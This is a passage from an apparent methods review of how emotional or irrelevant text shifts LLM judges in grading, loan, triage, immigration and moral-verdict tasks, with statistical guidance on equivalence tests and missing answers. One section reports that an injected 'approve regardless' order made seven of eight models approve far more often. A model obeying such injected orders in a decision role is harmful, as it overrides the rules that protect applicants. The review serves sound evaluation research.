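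The second problem is that absolute shifts include noise, which is largest for uncertain items. Temkit reports a correlation of 0.47 between baseline entropy and the absolute bias score. Some correlation would appear even if conversation history had no effect, since chance alone moves an evenly split item by about 18 points and a truly certain item by none. The signed effects are better evidence, and they were also larger for uncertain items.

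### Showing that an effect is negligible

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that emotional text has no effect, because a small or noisy test can miss a real one. To test whether the shift is smaller than a margin chosen in advance, researchers can use an equivalence test. They calculate the 90% confidence interval for the signed shift and check whether it lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure uses two tests, one for each end of the margin, each with a 5% risk of error.

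Showing that a shift is smaller than a given size takes slightly more data than detecting a shift of that size. If the true shift is zero and the failure rate is 50%, a study needs about 4,760 independent verdicts per condition to have an 80% chance of showing that the shift is within three percentage points of zero.

Setting the margin requires a judgment about how large a shift would matter in practice. Chun and Elkins chose three percentage points and compared it with tolerances in the fields they studied: differences of 4 to 5% in loan approval rates, about 5% disagreement between triage staff, and rounding bands of 2 to 3% for grades. The triage figure is a weak justification because nurses who disagree may err in both directions, while emotional text could make a model err in the same direction every time. In a system that decides 100,000 loan applications a year, a three-point shift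 changes the outcome for 3,000 people.

A statistically significant effect can also be negligible. In an extension to immigration cases, Chun and Elkins found a shift of 0.8 points with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 1.1, which excludes zero but lies well within three points of it. Similarly, Vaugrante and Hagendorff, who used large samples, found that ratings from 67% of their 240 judge designs differed significantly from human ratings, but only 7% of the designs were off by more than 0.3 points on the seven-point scale.

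If nobody set a margin beforehand, researchers can report the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval, as *A Calibrated Instrument* does. Readers can then compare that range with their own tolerance. Even when the average shift is within the margin, the shift for some models or types of item may be outside it, so each group that matters needs its own test.

Bayes factors offer another way to support a null result. The factor BF₀₁ is the probability of the data if there is no effect, divided by their probability if there is one. A value of 10 means the data are ten times as likely with no effect as with one. To calculate it, researchers must specify which effects they would expect if the null were false, and that choice can determine the answer.

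Chun and Elkins expected effects on the scale of those in human framing studies, with a typical *h* of around 0.3, and obtained a Bayes factor of 18.7. When they varied this expectation from 0.1 to 1.0, the factor rose from 6.2 to 62.5. They take this as a sign that the conclusion is robust. But the factor grows almost in proportion to the expected effect, because it becomes easier to reject an alternative that predicts huge effects. When the observed effect is close to zero,

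$$\text{BF}_{01} \approx \frac{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}{s}$$

where τ is the expected scale of the effect and *s* is the standard error. A standard error of 0.016 reproduces all of their figures. With the same data and an expected *h* of 0.02, which is about one percentage point here, the Bayes factor falls to about 1.6. The data are therefore strong evidence against effects as large as those in people, and almost no evidence against a one-point shift. The equivalence test is easier to interpret because it names the largest effect that remains plausible.

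### Missing answers

Models sometimes refuse, break the required format or write "it depends". Dropping those answers is safe only if the missing verdicts would have resembled the others. Emotional text may make that assumption false, for example if it leads a model to offer condolences instead of a grade.

Researchers can calculate how much missing answers could matter without guessing what they would have been. If a share *m* of the answers is missing and the failure rate among the rest is *p*, the overall failure rate lies between *p*(1 − *m*), if every missing answer would have been a pass, and *p*(1 − *m*) + *m*, if every one would have been a fail. The shift between two conditions reaches its extremes when all the missing answers are counted as passes in one condition and fails in the other. The range between those extremes is the sum of the two missing shares, so 5% missing in each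 condition leaves a range of ten percentage points.

Temkit couldn't extract a verdict from 7.1% of responses. The failure rate was 9.7% in fresh conversations and between 6.3% and 7.4% after the different histories. Filling in the missing verdicts in the two most extreme ways changed the overall effect from *d* = −0.17 to −0.32 or −0.03. The effect stayed negative in both cases, but its size depends on what is assumed about the missing verdicts.

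The program that extracts verdicts can also create a bias. Temkit's first version had 12 patterns for recognizing "no" and 10 for "yes", and checked for "no" first, so it read many hedged answers as "no". A symmetric version reclassified 1,643 responses from "no" to "yes" and moved the overall effect from −0.14 to −0.17.

Failures to give a usable answer are a greater concern when they are more common in one condition than the other. In Chun and Elkins's experiment, Mistral-7B approved 2.6 percentage points fewer cases after emotional text than after neutral text, and was the only model whose interval excluded zero. It also failed more often after neutral text. The paper gives the failure rates as 24.6% after neutral text and 17.8% after emotional text, but its counts of valid responses imply 12.4% and 6.6%.

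Chun and Elkins calculated that the 63 extra missing answers could shift the result by up to 5.8 points, and they rightly call the finding suggestive. That bound is too narrow, because it holds only if the remaining missing answers balance out between the conditions. The full range is 19 points wide with the lower failure rates and 42 points wide with the higher ones, so we can't tell from the data whether emotional text made Mistral-7B stricter, more lenient or neither.

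Preventing missing answers is better than calculating bounds for them afterwards. Researchers can allow the same number of retries in every condition, and should report the failure rate as a separate outcome, because a sad message that makes a grader refuse to grade has changed the grader's behavior even if the grades it does give stay the same.

### Reading the result

The university's two-point drop, measured with ten message sets, has a standard error of 1.03, a 95% interval from −4.3 to +0.3, and a 90% interval from −3.9 to −0.1. Both intervals are wider than usual because ten sets give only a rough estimate of how much stories differ. If the university had chosen a margin of one point, it could claim neither an effect nor the absence of one. With 40 message sets and the same average drop, the 95% interval would run from −3.3 to −0.7, which would show an effect but not whether it exceeds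 the margin.

| Result | Signed shift | Other evidence needed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 95% interval excludes zero; 90% interval extends beyond the margin | The result survives the bounds for missing answers and the correction for multiple tests | The emotional text shifts the judgment. Report the direction and the range of plausible sizes |
| Positive but negligible | 95% interval excludes zero; 90% interval lies inside the margin | As above, with a margin set in advance | The effect exists but is too small to matter on average |
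| Null | 95% interval includes zero; 90% interval lies inside the margin | The positive control changed the verdict, readers recognized the emotion, and enough items were uncertain at baseline | Any average effect is smaller than the margin for this task and these texts |
| Opposite effects | 90% interval lies inside the margin | The absolute shift clearly exceeds the shift between two neutral texts | The text moves individual verdicts in both directions. Look for the items or emotions that differ, then test them on new data |
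| Inconclusive | 95% interval includes zero; 90% interval extends beyond the margin | None; a failed positive control or wide bounds for missing answers also put a result here | The test can't settle the question. Fix any failed check, then add emotional texts before adding runs |

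## Testing graders and decisions under written rules

Chun and Elkins found almost no effect when they gave models emotional pleas along with grade appeals, loan applications and emergency triage cases. This is good evidence that a plea won't make a model depart from a clear rule. It is weaker evidence about the bereaved student's message, because most of the cases left little room for judgment and the emotion came from the person asking for the decision. Studies of batch judging, emotional answers and benchmark accuracy fill some of these gaps, but none tests the grading example directly.

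### Nine cases with clear answers

The main experiment has nine cases. In each one, the stated rules and facts determine the right decision.

| Area | Decisive fact | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Grade appeal | Appeal 48 hours after the exam deadline, with no outside documentation | Deny |
| Grade appeal | Only a roommate's letter to support a claim of illness | Deny |
| Grade appeal | A system log showing that the upload failed at the deadline | Approve |
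| Loan | Credit score of 672, with a minimum of 680 | Deny |
| Loan | Debt payments at 45.2% of income, with a limit of 40% | Deny |
| Loan | Credit score of 695 and debt payments at 32.1% of income | Approve |
| Triage | Blood oxygen at 96% and a heart rate of 88 | Wait |
| Triage | Blood oxygen at 98% and a heart rate of 75, but the patient feels ill | Wait |
| Triage | Blood oxygen at 89%, when anything below 92% means priority | Prioritize |

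The prompt contains the rules and an instruction to consider only admissible facts. The emotional or neutral passage follows the facts in its own labeled block. The model then returns a decision, the rules it applied, the facts it used and the material it ignored. Eight models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3-8B, answered each prompt 20 times.

Approval, or priority in the triage cases, was 0.1 percentage points less common after emotional text than after neutral text (95% interval −1.7 to +1.4). More intense passages had no larger effect. The shifts were −0.1 points for the mildest passages, +0.6 for the moderate ones and −0.6 for the most intense.

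That interval is wider than necessary because it counts the difference between easy approvals and easy denials as noise. A regression that accounts for the cases and models gives a shift of −0.3 points, with an interval from −0.7 to +0.1. The regression doesn't account for differences between the passages, but any average effect of these particular texts is probably smaller than one point.

In the positive control, Chun and Elkins changed a fact that should have reversed the decision. The overall pass rate was 82.2%, but models got 97 to 100% of the new decisions right in four loan and triage cases and only 44.1% and 55.3% in two of the grade appeals. A model that often misses relevant evidence might miss a plea for the same reason, so the null result is weakest in the area closest to grading.

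The models did detect the emotional text. About 54% of answers after an emotional passage listed something emotional among the material the model had ignored, compared with 5% after a neutral one. DeepSeek R1, which shows its reasoning, mentioned the passage and explicitly rejected it every time. This resembles human discounting, except that people in the mood experiments had to work out for themselves that their feelings were irrelevant, whereas the models had already been told so in the prompt.

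### Removing the instructions to ignore emotion

The models might have ignored the pleas only because the prompt included instructions to ignore them. Chun and Elkins tested this by removing those instructions and other aids. They also tried different answer formats, models and cases.

| Change to the experiment | Shift in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to ignore the passage | +1.0 | −2.5 to +4.6 |
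| No rule against hardship stories, and the passage placed among the facts | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 |
| Answer contains only the decision and the rules cited | −0.1 | −3.5 to +3.3 |
| Answer in ordinary prose | −0.8 | −4.2 to +2.8 |
| Two reasoning models | −1.4 | −9.3 to +6.5 |
| Unusual cutoffs, such as a credit score of 723 | +0.2 | −7.3 to +7.7 |
| More persuasive passages written by another model | +0.6 | −3.6 to +4.8 |

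Every interval includes zero, and Chun and Elkins describe even the hardest condition as within their margin of three points. Its estimate of +2.4 is within the margin, but its interval extends to +5.8. Only three of the 12 experiments in their summary have 95% intervals entirely inside the margin. With the 90% intervals used in an equivalence test, four would.

Some of these results are stronger than their intervals suggest. With the unusual cutoffs, every model made the right decision every time, so approval rates in each case were identical after emotional and neutral text. The interval is still 15 points wide because the analysis does not account for the pairing of cases. The two reasoning models also showed no shift in any individual case, and their average of −1.4 came from missing answers. The +2.4 result is the most worth repeating, because an applicant's statement in a real file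 often appears among the facts without being marked as irrelevant.

The reported flip rate in the test of persuasive passages is 43%, compared with 2.9% in the main experiment, although the average shift is close to zero. This difference is unexplained. If about a third of verdicts are approvals, pairing verdicts at random from different cases would produce a flip rate of about 45%. The 43% may therefore come from a matching error rather than from passages changing many decisions in both directions.

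An order to approve regardless had a much larger effect than any plea. When Chun and Elkins added one, the approval rate rose from 33.8% to 84.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed, while the other seven models approved 47 to 70 percentage points more often. A sentence outside the case facts could therefore change these seven models' decisions. But the order came at the start of the prompt and read like an instruction from the operator, so it differed from the pleas in position and authority as well as emotion.

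### The limits of the null result

The most important factor is that the cases were easy. The four commercial and frontier models agreed with one another on 99.7% of decisions, so their verdicts, like the near-certain ones in the log-odds example, could hardly shift.

The emotional passages were also deliberate appeals. In one printed example, the writer pleads for compassion, describes days when they could not get out of bed, and asks the reader to consider "making an exception in my case". A model can recognize that as an attempt to influence the decision and set it aside. The bereaved student asks for nothing, so her message gives the model less reason to be lenient toward the next essay, but also less reason to guard against being influenced.

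The neutral text printed as the counterpart to that plea has 64 words to the plea's 90, which exceeds the stated 10% limit on differences in length. It also includes a request that the office evaluate the case strictly by the rules. If models followed that request and the plea made them more lenient, the gap between conditions would widen, making a null result more convincing. But if both texts made models stricter, the effects would cancel. The main experiment can't rule this out because it had no condition without added text.

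Chun and Elkins say that the effect on models is about 100 times smaller than comparable effects on people. Their human figures, Cohen's *h* of 0.3 to 0.8, come mostly from two kinds of research. In framing studies, people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as lives saved or lives lost. In studies of inadmissible evidence, mock jurors hear evidence and are then told to disregard it. Such evidence may well be true, so a juror who can't disregard it is not reacting to an irrelevant mood.

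Incidental mood would be a fairer comparison, and the larger human studies of it found effects near zero for disgust and life satisfaction. People might also do well on these nine cases. A loan officer who sees a score of 672 and a minimum of 680 may deny the loan every time, whatever the applicant writes. Chun and Elkins call a human study of the same cases the most important next step. Without one, their experiment shows that models are steady on clear rules, but not that they are steadier than people.

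### Immigration cases and a judgment call

In their immigration extension, Chun and Elkins tested the same eight models on five decisions: family sponsorship, the deadline for claiming asylum, time in the country before naturalization, registration for temporary protection, and wages for a skilled-worker visa. Approvals rose by an average of 0.8 points after emotional text.

The most harrowing passages, accounts of torture and persecution, did not change the approval rate in the asylum case for any model. The largest shift for a single case was 2.1 points, in the naturalization decision. The largest for a single model was 6.1 points, in Llama-3-8B, with an interval from 3.2 to 8.7, outside the three-point margin. One eighth of 6.1 is about 0.8, so this one small model could account for the entire average. It also did poorly on the immigration positive control, which suggests that it applies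 the rules loosely in general.

Three further cases were meant to be borderline. One was the loan applicant described earlier, whom every model approved. The models gave mixed verdicts on another, a patient with intermittent confusion and vital signs near the limits, but those verdicts hardly differed after emotional text (−0.6 points, interval −11.1 to +10.6).

In the third case, a student had finished 40% of an assignment, and the rules required "substantial progress". Approvals rose by 8.2 points after emotional text (−1.5 to +17.9). Llama-3-8B approved 50 points more often and Grok 4.1 Fast 37 points more often, while the other six models combined approved slightly less often. With about 20 answers per condition, a gap of 50 points is roughly three standard errors, which is hard to dismiss as chance even though it is the largest gap among 24 combinations of model and case. But each case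 used only one level and style of emotional passage, so something else in the wording could have caused the shift.

Chun and Elkins treat this as a lead to follow up, which seems right. It fits the prediction from research on people that judgments of ambiguous items shift more. Grading an essay is also more like judging "substantial progress" than like comparing 672 with 680.

### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

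Temkit's study of batch judging has more uncertain items, but it varies earlier verdicts, not emotion. The twelve models judged each item either in a fresh conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no" in one condition, 90% "yes" in another and evenly split in a third. A "yes" always meant approval: the code was ready to use, the comment was appropriate or the meal was healthy.

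The headline effect is *d* = −0.17, and ten of the twelve models showed a significant shift. As explained earlier, that figure combines results with opposite signs, and approvals rose after all three kinds of history. The printed examples and a separate analysis of token probabilities also suggest a rise. When all results are scored in the same direction, the average rise is about nine points, although the missing answers make the exact size uncertain.

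Negative histories had a stronger effect than positive ones. On the same items, Temkit found that a mostly "no" history moved verdicts 1.52 times as far as a mostly "yes" history. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" in all ten fresh conversations, but approved it all ten times after ten mostly negative turns. Contrast plausibly explains part of this change, since a rude remark looks mild after threats and hate speech. It can't explain all of it, because approvals also rose after mostly positive histories.

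The effect was larger on items where the model's answers in fresh conversations were less consistent. *d* was −0.36 on items where those answers were most evenly split and −0.15 on items where they were always the same. Judgments also shifted more in code review than in the other two tasks, and code review was the task on which five human raters agreed least about which items were clear.

On average, five turns of history moved verdicts about as much as fifty. In a smaller test with two models, five mostly negative turns had a similar effect whether they came at the beginning, came at the end or were scattered through a fifty-turn conversation. Temkit did not test fewer than five turns, so a single earlier message could have a smaller effect or the same one. Longer histories may still increase the effect in some models, since Llama 3.2 3B's probability of saying "yes" kept rising between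 five and fifty turns.

In a follow-up that comes closer to testing unrelated text, Temkit replaced the earlier judgments with 50 trivia questions and answers, such as the capital of France, then asked two models to review code. Llama 3.2 3B's rate of "no" verdicts fell by 18 points after the trivia, compared with 45 points after an even mix of judgments. GPT-4.1 Nano's rate fell by 5 points after the trivia, which was not significant, and by 30 points after the judgments. Unemotional, irrelevant conversation can therefore change a verdict, but a history of judging had a much larger effect in both models.

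This complicates any test of emotion in a real queue. A moderation queue full of abusive comments contains both strong emotion and a long run of rejections. If the next comment gets a gentler verdict, the earlier rejections could explain it even if anger or distress had no effect. The direction of the change could also mislead, because affect-as-information predicts that an unpleasant message makes the next judgment harsher, while contrast predicts that a terrible item makes the next one look better. To isolate the effect of emotion, researchers need to vary it while keeping the earlier verdicts the same.

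### Emotion in the answer being graded

LLM judges have reacted strongly to emotional language in the answers they grade. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, gave six judges pairs of answers to factual questions, one better than the other. They then had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite one answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone and asked the judges to choose again.

When the better answer was rewritten to sound angry, GPT-4o kept its original choice only 24% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26%. The rates were not much higher for sad and fearful versions, but cheerful ones left 73% of GPT-4o's choices and 61% of Claude's unchanged. Randomness can't explain these shifts, because both models repeated their choices more than 99% of the time when the answers stayed the same. Rewriting the worse answer left at least 97% of their choices unchanged, which is consistent with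 a bias against emotional answers. The rewriting may also have made some answers less clear. Ye and colleagues can't rule this out, because they compared the emotional versions with the originals and not with an unemotional rewrite.

In one printed example, Claude described the angry answer as "more direct and technically precise" but chose the other because the angry tone might put users off. That could be reasonable if the rubric includes courtesy. Claude's choice was based on the tone of the answer itself, so the example doesn't show that another student's anger would lower the grade.

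Another test in the same paper is closer to incidental text, though without emotional content. Ye and colleagues added a meaningless statement to the system prompt, such as one saying that Assistant A loves eating pasta. The share of verdicts that changed was 4 to 19 percentage points higher, depending on the judge, than when the judge simply repeated the comparison. The judges date from 2024, and newer models may do better. The test would be easy to adapt to emotional content by comparing a neutral remark with an emotional one of the same length.

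### Accuracy after an emotional sentence

Emotional sentences have much smaller effects on questions with a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues tested four models with six emotions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. When the emotional sentence came before the question, the largest drop in accuracy among the 24 pairs of model and emotion was 1.8 points, from 94.7% to 92.9% for gpt-oss with an angry sentence. Moving the sentence to the middle or end made little difference. Paraphrasing the problem lowered accuracy more, by up to 7.8 points.

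Results varied more on SocialIQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions, but no emotion consistently helped or hurt. Emotion may matter more when a question is about social life, or these questions may have less clear answers, so that any extra sentence has more effect on the model's answers.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a small program to choose which emotional sentence to add to each question. Its choices led to better results than using a single fixed emotion did on average, which they take as evidence that emotion carries a usable signal. But they did not train a similar program to choose among six neutral sentences, so the benefit may come from having several prompts to choose from, whatever their emotion.

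Accuracy can also miss changes in a grader's behavior. It stays the same when a model switches from one wrong answer to another, and an essay has no answer key to establish whether 68 or 72 is the correct score. Reichman and colleagues found that a passage's emotional tone changes a model's attention patterns in ways that correlate with its question answering, but the model needed that passage to answer the questions.

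### An experiment on open-ended grading

No model in these studies grades an open-ended piece of work after reading a stranger's emotional message. The university could study this by extending its earlier test with the seminar emails.

The test would start with 200 unpublished essays that two teachers have already graded. Half should be essays whose grades from the model vary across fresh conversations, since those grades are the easiest to shift. Before each essay, the conversation would include another student's essay with a cover note and a prewritten grade. The note would be sad, angry, frightened, happy or neutral, and a second set of neutral notes would measure the noise. The earlier essay would stay the same, but its grade would be either 55 or 70, chosen at random and matched across the emotional and neutral versions. This would separate the effect of the note from that of an earlier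 harsh grade.

The model would grade each new essay for overall quality and, in a separate run, for something checkable, such as whether it cites at least five sources. If emotion acts through a general impression, it should affect the quality grade more than the checkable one. Grades from fresh conversations would be the baseline, and removing a paragraph worth five points would be the positive control.

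The noise measurement matters because trivial changes to a rubric can change the grades. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) had five models score answers from 1 to 5. Changing only the order of the rubric's levels, or labeling them with letters or Roman numerals instead of ordinary numbers, altered between 16% and 52% of scores, depending on the model and the data. If sad notes changed a quarter of the grades, that result would therefore mean little without the same figure for neutral notes.

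Suppose the university writes 40 sets of notes and grades every essay once with the sad note and once with the neutral note from each set, for a total of 16,000 grades. With the variation assumed earlier between essays, message sets and runs, the standard error would be about 0.56 points, and the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 1.6 points. Chun and Elkins collected about as many answers in their main experiment for $5.35 in model fees. Essays are longer, and stronger models cost more, but the expense would still be modest.

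The same notes could come before peer reviews of research papers, or before pairs of answers from which the model picks the better one. The university could take the pairs from BiGGen Bench and FLASK, the sources Li and colleagues used, which contain several thousand model answers with human scores. It should pair answers with similar scores, because a large difference in quality would leave little room for the notes to shift the model's choice.

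| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Sad, angry and frightened notes all lower the overall grade, happy notes raise it, and the checkable grade stays the same | Grades follow valence, as affect-as-information and mood-congruent priming predict |
| Sad notes raise grades and angry notes lower them | Valence alone is not the cause; the model may have learned to respond gently to grief |
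| All notes, including neutral ones, move grades equally from baseline | The earlier turn has an effect, but its emotion does not |
| Grades depend on whether the earlier essay got 55 or 70, but not on the note | Earlier verdicts have an effect, as in batch judging |
| Notes make no difference beyond the chosen margin, while the missing paragraph lowers the grade | Any average effect of such notes is too small to matter for these essays |

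## Testing moral verdicts

Moral questions have no fixed cutoff like a minimum credit score, so unrelated emotion can affect the answer more than it can under a written rule. Some of the largest shifts in the research on models are in moral verdicts, but their size depends heavily on the question. Unpleasant stories made GPT-4.1 much more likely to call other people's everyday acts wrong, but hardly changed what it would do itself in a clear-cut dilemma.

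Both findings come from Shaw and colleagues, who put 30 short stories and 30 images before moral questions. A third of each set was pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. They tested the stories on three collections of questions:

- **MoralChoice** asks the model to choose between two actions. In 687 clear-cut dilemmas, one action is plainly right, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. In another 680, both actions break some moral rule, as when a relative wants help to die.
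- **Norm Bank** describes everyday situations. The model judged 500 of them as good, acceptable or wrong.
- **Am I the Asshole** is a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. The model gave one of five verdicts on 250 posts, with a short explanation.

Shaw and colleagues paired every story with every question. They calculated the probability of each answer directly instead of sampling answers, and treated stories and questions as random effects. The table gives the effect of the unpleasant stories in percentage points, compared first with no story and then with a neutral one.

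| Model | Moral choice, clear-cut dilemmas: from baseline | From neutral | "Wrong", Norm Bank: from baseline | From neutral | Poster at fault, Reddit: from baseline | From neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −2 | −2 | +48 | +53 | −4 | +5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −30 | −9 | +31 | +24 | 0 | −1 |
| Qwen3-4B | −3 | −3 | +24 | +38 | −18 | −26 |
| GPT-4.1 | −1 | −1 | +32 | +25 | +4 | +4 |

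### Choosing an action

Most of the 30-point drop in Llama-3.2-3B described earlier also appeared after neutral stories. Unpleasant stories lowered moral choices by 1 to 9 points compared with neutral ones, and only the drops for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B were statistically significant. In a side test of model size, moral choices dropped further in two other Gemma models, by 11 and 14 points. The effects of pleasant and neutral stories did not differ significantly in any of the four main models.

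Percentage points can make the stronger models look steadier than they are. GPT-4.1's average probability of choosing the immoral action was 0.27% after neutral stories and 1.41% after unpleasant ones, about five times as high. Llama-3.2-3B's rose from 25% to 34%. In log-odds, GPT-4.1's change is about 1.7 and Llama's about 0.4. This isn't evidence that GPT-4.1 is more sensitive, because its change wasn't significant and a handful of dilemmas could account for it. But its rise of only about one percentage point isn't good evidence that it is less sensitive either, because it was almost certain to choose the moral action after neutral stories.

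In the ambiguous dilemmas, Shaw and colleagues report absolute shifts from baseline of 10 to 21 points across all four models, but neutral stories caused shifts nearly as large as emotional ones did. GPT-4.1, for example, shifted by 11.4 points after unpleasant stories and 10.2 after neutral ones. The largest difference between the two, in Gemma-3-4B, was 1.7 points. These results show that putting a story before the question affects the models' answers, but they provide little evidence about whether the story's emotion matters.

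Images had weaker effects than text. Unpleasant images, such as a picture of garbage, lowered moral choices in clear-cut dilemmas by 0.5 to 1.4 points compared with neutral images. These differences were significant in all three vision models tested. However, the prompt followed each image with "Later, you see the scene in the image" and then the dilemma. This wording could imply that the garbage is part of the dilemma's setting, which would make it less clearly irrelevant.

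### Judging other people's acts

The Norm Bank results are much harder to dismiss. Unpleasant stories raised the probability of "wrong" by 24 to 53 points compared with neutral stories, and the difference was significant in every model. Averaged across the models, all ten unpleasant stories had this effect, so the result doesn't depend on the story about the drunk who grabs the reader's sleeve. Nine of the ten pleasant stories made "wrong" less likely than at baseline.

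Comparing with baseline would also have misled here, this time by understating the effect of unpleasant stories. They made Qwen3-4B 24 points more likely to answer "wrong" than at baseline, but 38 points more likely than after neutral stories, which had themselves lowered the rate by 13 points.

Shaw and colleagues say that effects were consistently smaller in GPT-4.1 than in the other models. That holds for MoralChoice, where GPT-4.1 almost never chose an immoral action, but not for Norm Bank. On Norm Bank, its share of "wrong" verdicts rose from 61% after neutral stories to 87% after unpleasant ones, a slightly larger change than Llama's.

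"Harsher" may not be the right word for the most extreme result. After unpleasant stories, Gemma-3-4B gave "wrong" an average probability of 99.7%. With no story, it had given "good" 28% and "acceptable" 21%. A model that calls almost everything wrong is no longer distinguishing between acts. It may have been judging the story instead of the situation, or playing the part of someone who had just had a horrible experience. The second reading fits the prompt's wording, in which "you" had the experience and "later, you are asked to evaluate" a scenario.

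Researchers could easily check both possibilities. They could add questions with an obvious answer, such as whether it is wrong to return a lost wallet, and see whether the model still answers "wrong". They could also give the bad experience to a stranger in an earlier, finished conversation. If the shift then disappeared, the original result would have more to do with role-play than with the effect of stray emotional text. The result would still matter to an operator who gives a moderation model an emotional persona, but much less to one whose model reads an upsetting message before the next case.

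People seem unlikely to react this strongly. In the research on disgust, reading about something disgusting had essentially no effect on moral judgment. Nobody has given people these stories with the Norm Bank questions, though, so the comparison is indirect.

### Longer disputes from Reddit

The test on Reddit posts used the same stories, again in the system prompt, but the models' verdicts no longer shifted in the same direction. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones made Qwen3-4B 26 points less likely to find the poster at fault, whereas on Norm Bank they had made it 38 points more likely to say "wrong". GPT-4.1 and Gemma-3-4B became 4 to 5 points more likely to blame the poster, but neither change was significant, and Llama-3.2-3B's verdicts barely changed.

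Shaw and colleagues suggest that a story's emotion has less predictable effects when the case already contains a lot of other material. Alternatively, Qwen3-4B may have attributed the story's bad experience to the Reddit poster, who writes in the first person and asks for a verdict on themselves. This may have made the model less likely to blame the poster, who seemed to be having a hard time. Norm Bank describes someone else's behavior in a short phrase, with less about the person that could elicit sympathy. Rewriting the posts in the third person, and separately cutting them to one sentence, would help show which explanation is right.

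Whatever the cause, these results rule out the simple prediction that unpleasant text makes models harsher. They also show why a test should use the kind of case the real system will handle. A company that tested its complaint-handling model on one-line situations might correct for harshness when the model was too lenient on full-length complaints.

### "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy"

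In Shaw and colleagues' experiments, the emotion comes from a separate story, while *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) adds it to the act being judged. Saim and Jiang took 4,678 situations from Reddit on which people's moral views differ and had GPT-5.1 write a pleasant and an unpleasant version of each. For example, someone who buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting from a shelter does so "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7.

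| Model | Shift with a pleasant emotion | Shift with an unpleasant emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |

Smaller models generally shifted more, and the two strongest, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, shifted by less than a quarter of a point. The test included no neutral phrase such as "feeling awake", so the gap between the two emotional versions is a better guide to the effect of emotion than the shifts from the original. That gap is 2.36 points for Qwen-3-8B, 0.36 for GPT-5.1 and 0.05 for Gemini-3-Flash.

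A second test used 1,008 claims about what someone deserves, in groups of four. In one group, a woman says she is justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner. Depending on the claim, her reason is their anniversary, her birthday, his brother's death, or her having cheated on him. The first two claims count as reasonable and the others as unreasonable. Adding emotional content reversed the models' ranking of the reasonable and unreasonable pairs in up to 20% of groups for Llama-3.1-8B, the highest rate, and in 3 or 4% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash.

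These reversal rates should be read with caution. Saim and Jiang's formula counts a tie after the emotional phrase as a reversal, and averaging two whole-number ratings easily produces ties. A reversal can also be an improvement, if the model originally had the pair in the wrong order. Without a second rating of the original claims, we can't tell how many of the 3 or 4% would have reversed anyway.

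The prompt's wording may also have encouraged the shifts by implying that ratings should change, which is known as a demand effect. According to the paper's main text, models rated each version independently, but the appendix describes a prompt that showed all three versions together, asked for a comparison with the original, and told the model to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added".

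### Whose emotion it is

In Saim and Jiang's prompts, the emotion belongs to the person being judged, at the time of the act, so it is evidence about why they did it and how they regard it. Most people consider that relevant to a moral verdict. One of the four templates states the motive outright by beginning with "Out of", as in "Out of anger", and cutting your daughter off from the internet out of anger isn't morally the same as doing it out of love. Saim and Jiang nevertheless describe the emotions as not directly tied to the act, and compare their results with affect-as-information theory.

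Remorse generally made the models rate acts as more acceptable, and relief often made them rate acts as less acceptable. This is the opposite of what would be expected if the models were simply responding to how pleasant the words were. On situations where people largely agree, remorse raised Qwen-3-30B's ratings by 1.79 points, more than most pleasant emotions did in any model. Pride, another pleasant emotion, lowered Gemini-3-Flash's ratings by 0.38 points.

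This pattern makes sense if the models are judging the person. Someone who feels remorse knows they may have done wrong, while someone who feels relief may have expected to be caught. Saim and Jiang offer much the same explanation, but treat these two emotions as exceptions to an effect of valence. When they removed both, the unpleasant emotions lowered average ratings in all seven models, which they take as confirmation of that effect. But the remaining emotions don't help to separate the two explanations, because compassion and anger each shift ratings in the direction that both explanations predict.

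The claims about deserving something are a better test of the effect of irrelevant emotion. Whether a birthday justifies expecting dinner doesn't depend on whether the speaker is angry. Yet anger lowered Qwen-3-30B's ratings of reasonable claims by 2.02 points. That looks more like a mistake, although one could argue that someone who makes the claim angrily is being demanding.

To study incidental emotion with these materials, researchers could give the feeling to someone uninvolved, as in "While my neighbor was feeling remorse about an old quarrel, I bought a purebred puppy." If remorse still raised the rating, the word itself would be causing the increase; if not, the model would have been using the emotion as information about the buyer.

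### What the human raters could see

Saim and Jiang also asked four people to rate 100 of the situations. On average, their ratings rose by 0.20 with a pleasant emotion and by 0.25 with an unpleasant one. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show the systematic shifts found in models, and call this difference an alignment gap.

Four people are too few to support that conclusion. One rater's scores dropped by 0.26 with unpleasant emotions, while another's rose by 0.85. If we treat the four as a sample, a rough 95% interval for the average person's shift runs from −0.5 to +1.0 for unpleasant emotions and from −0.2 to +0.6 for pleasant ones. The average shifts of GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Flash and Llama-3.3-70B fall inside both intervals. The smallest Qwen model probably reacts more than people do, but the data can't show that the strongest models differ from people.

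Each person also rated all three versions, which made the added emotion obvious and easy to discount. We therefore can't infer from the small average shifts how they would respond if they saw only one version. Remorse still raised the ratings of all four people, which fits the view that they, like the models, saw it as a fact about the person being judged.

### Suffering that is part of the dilemma

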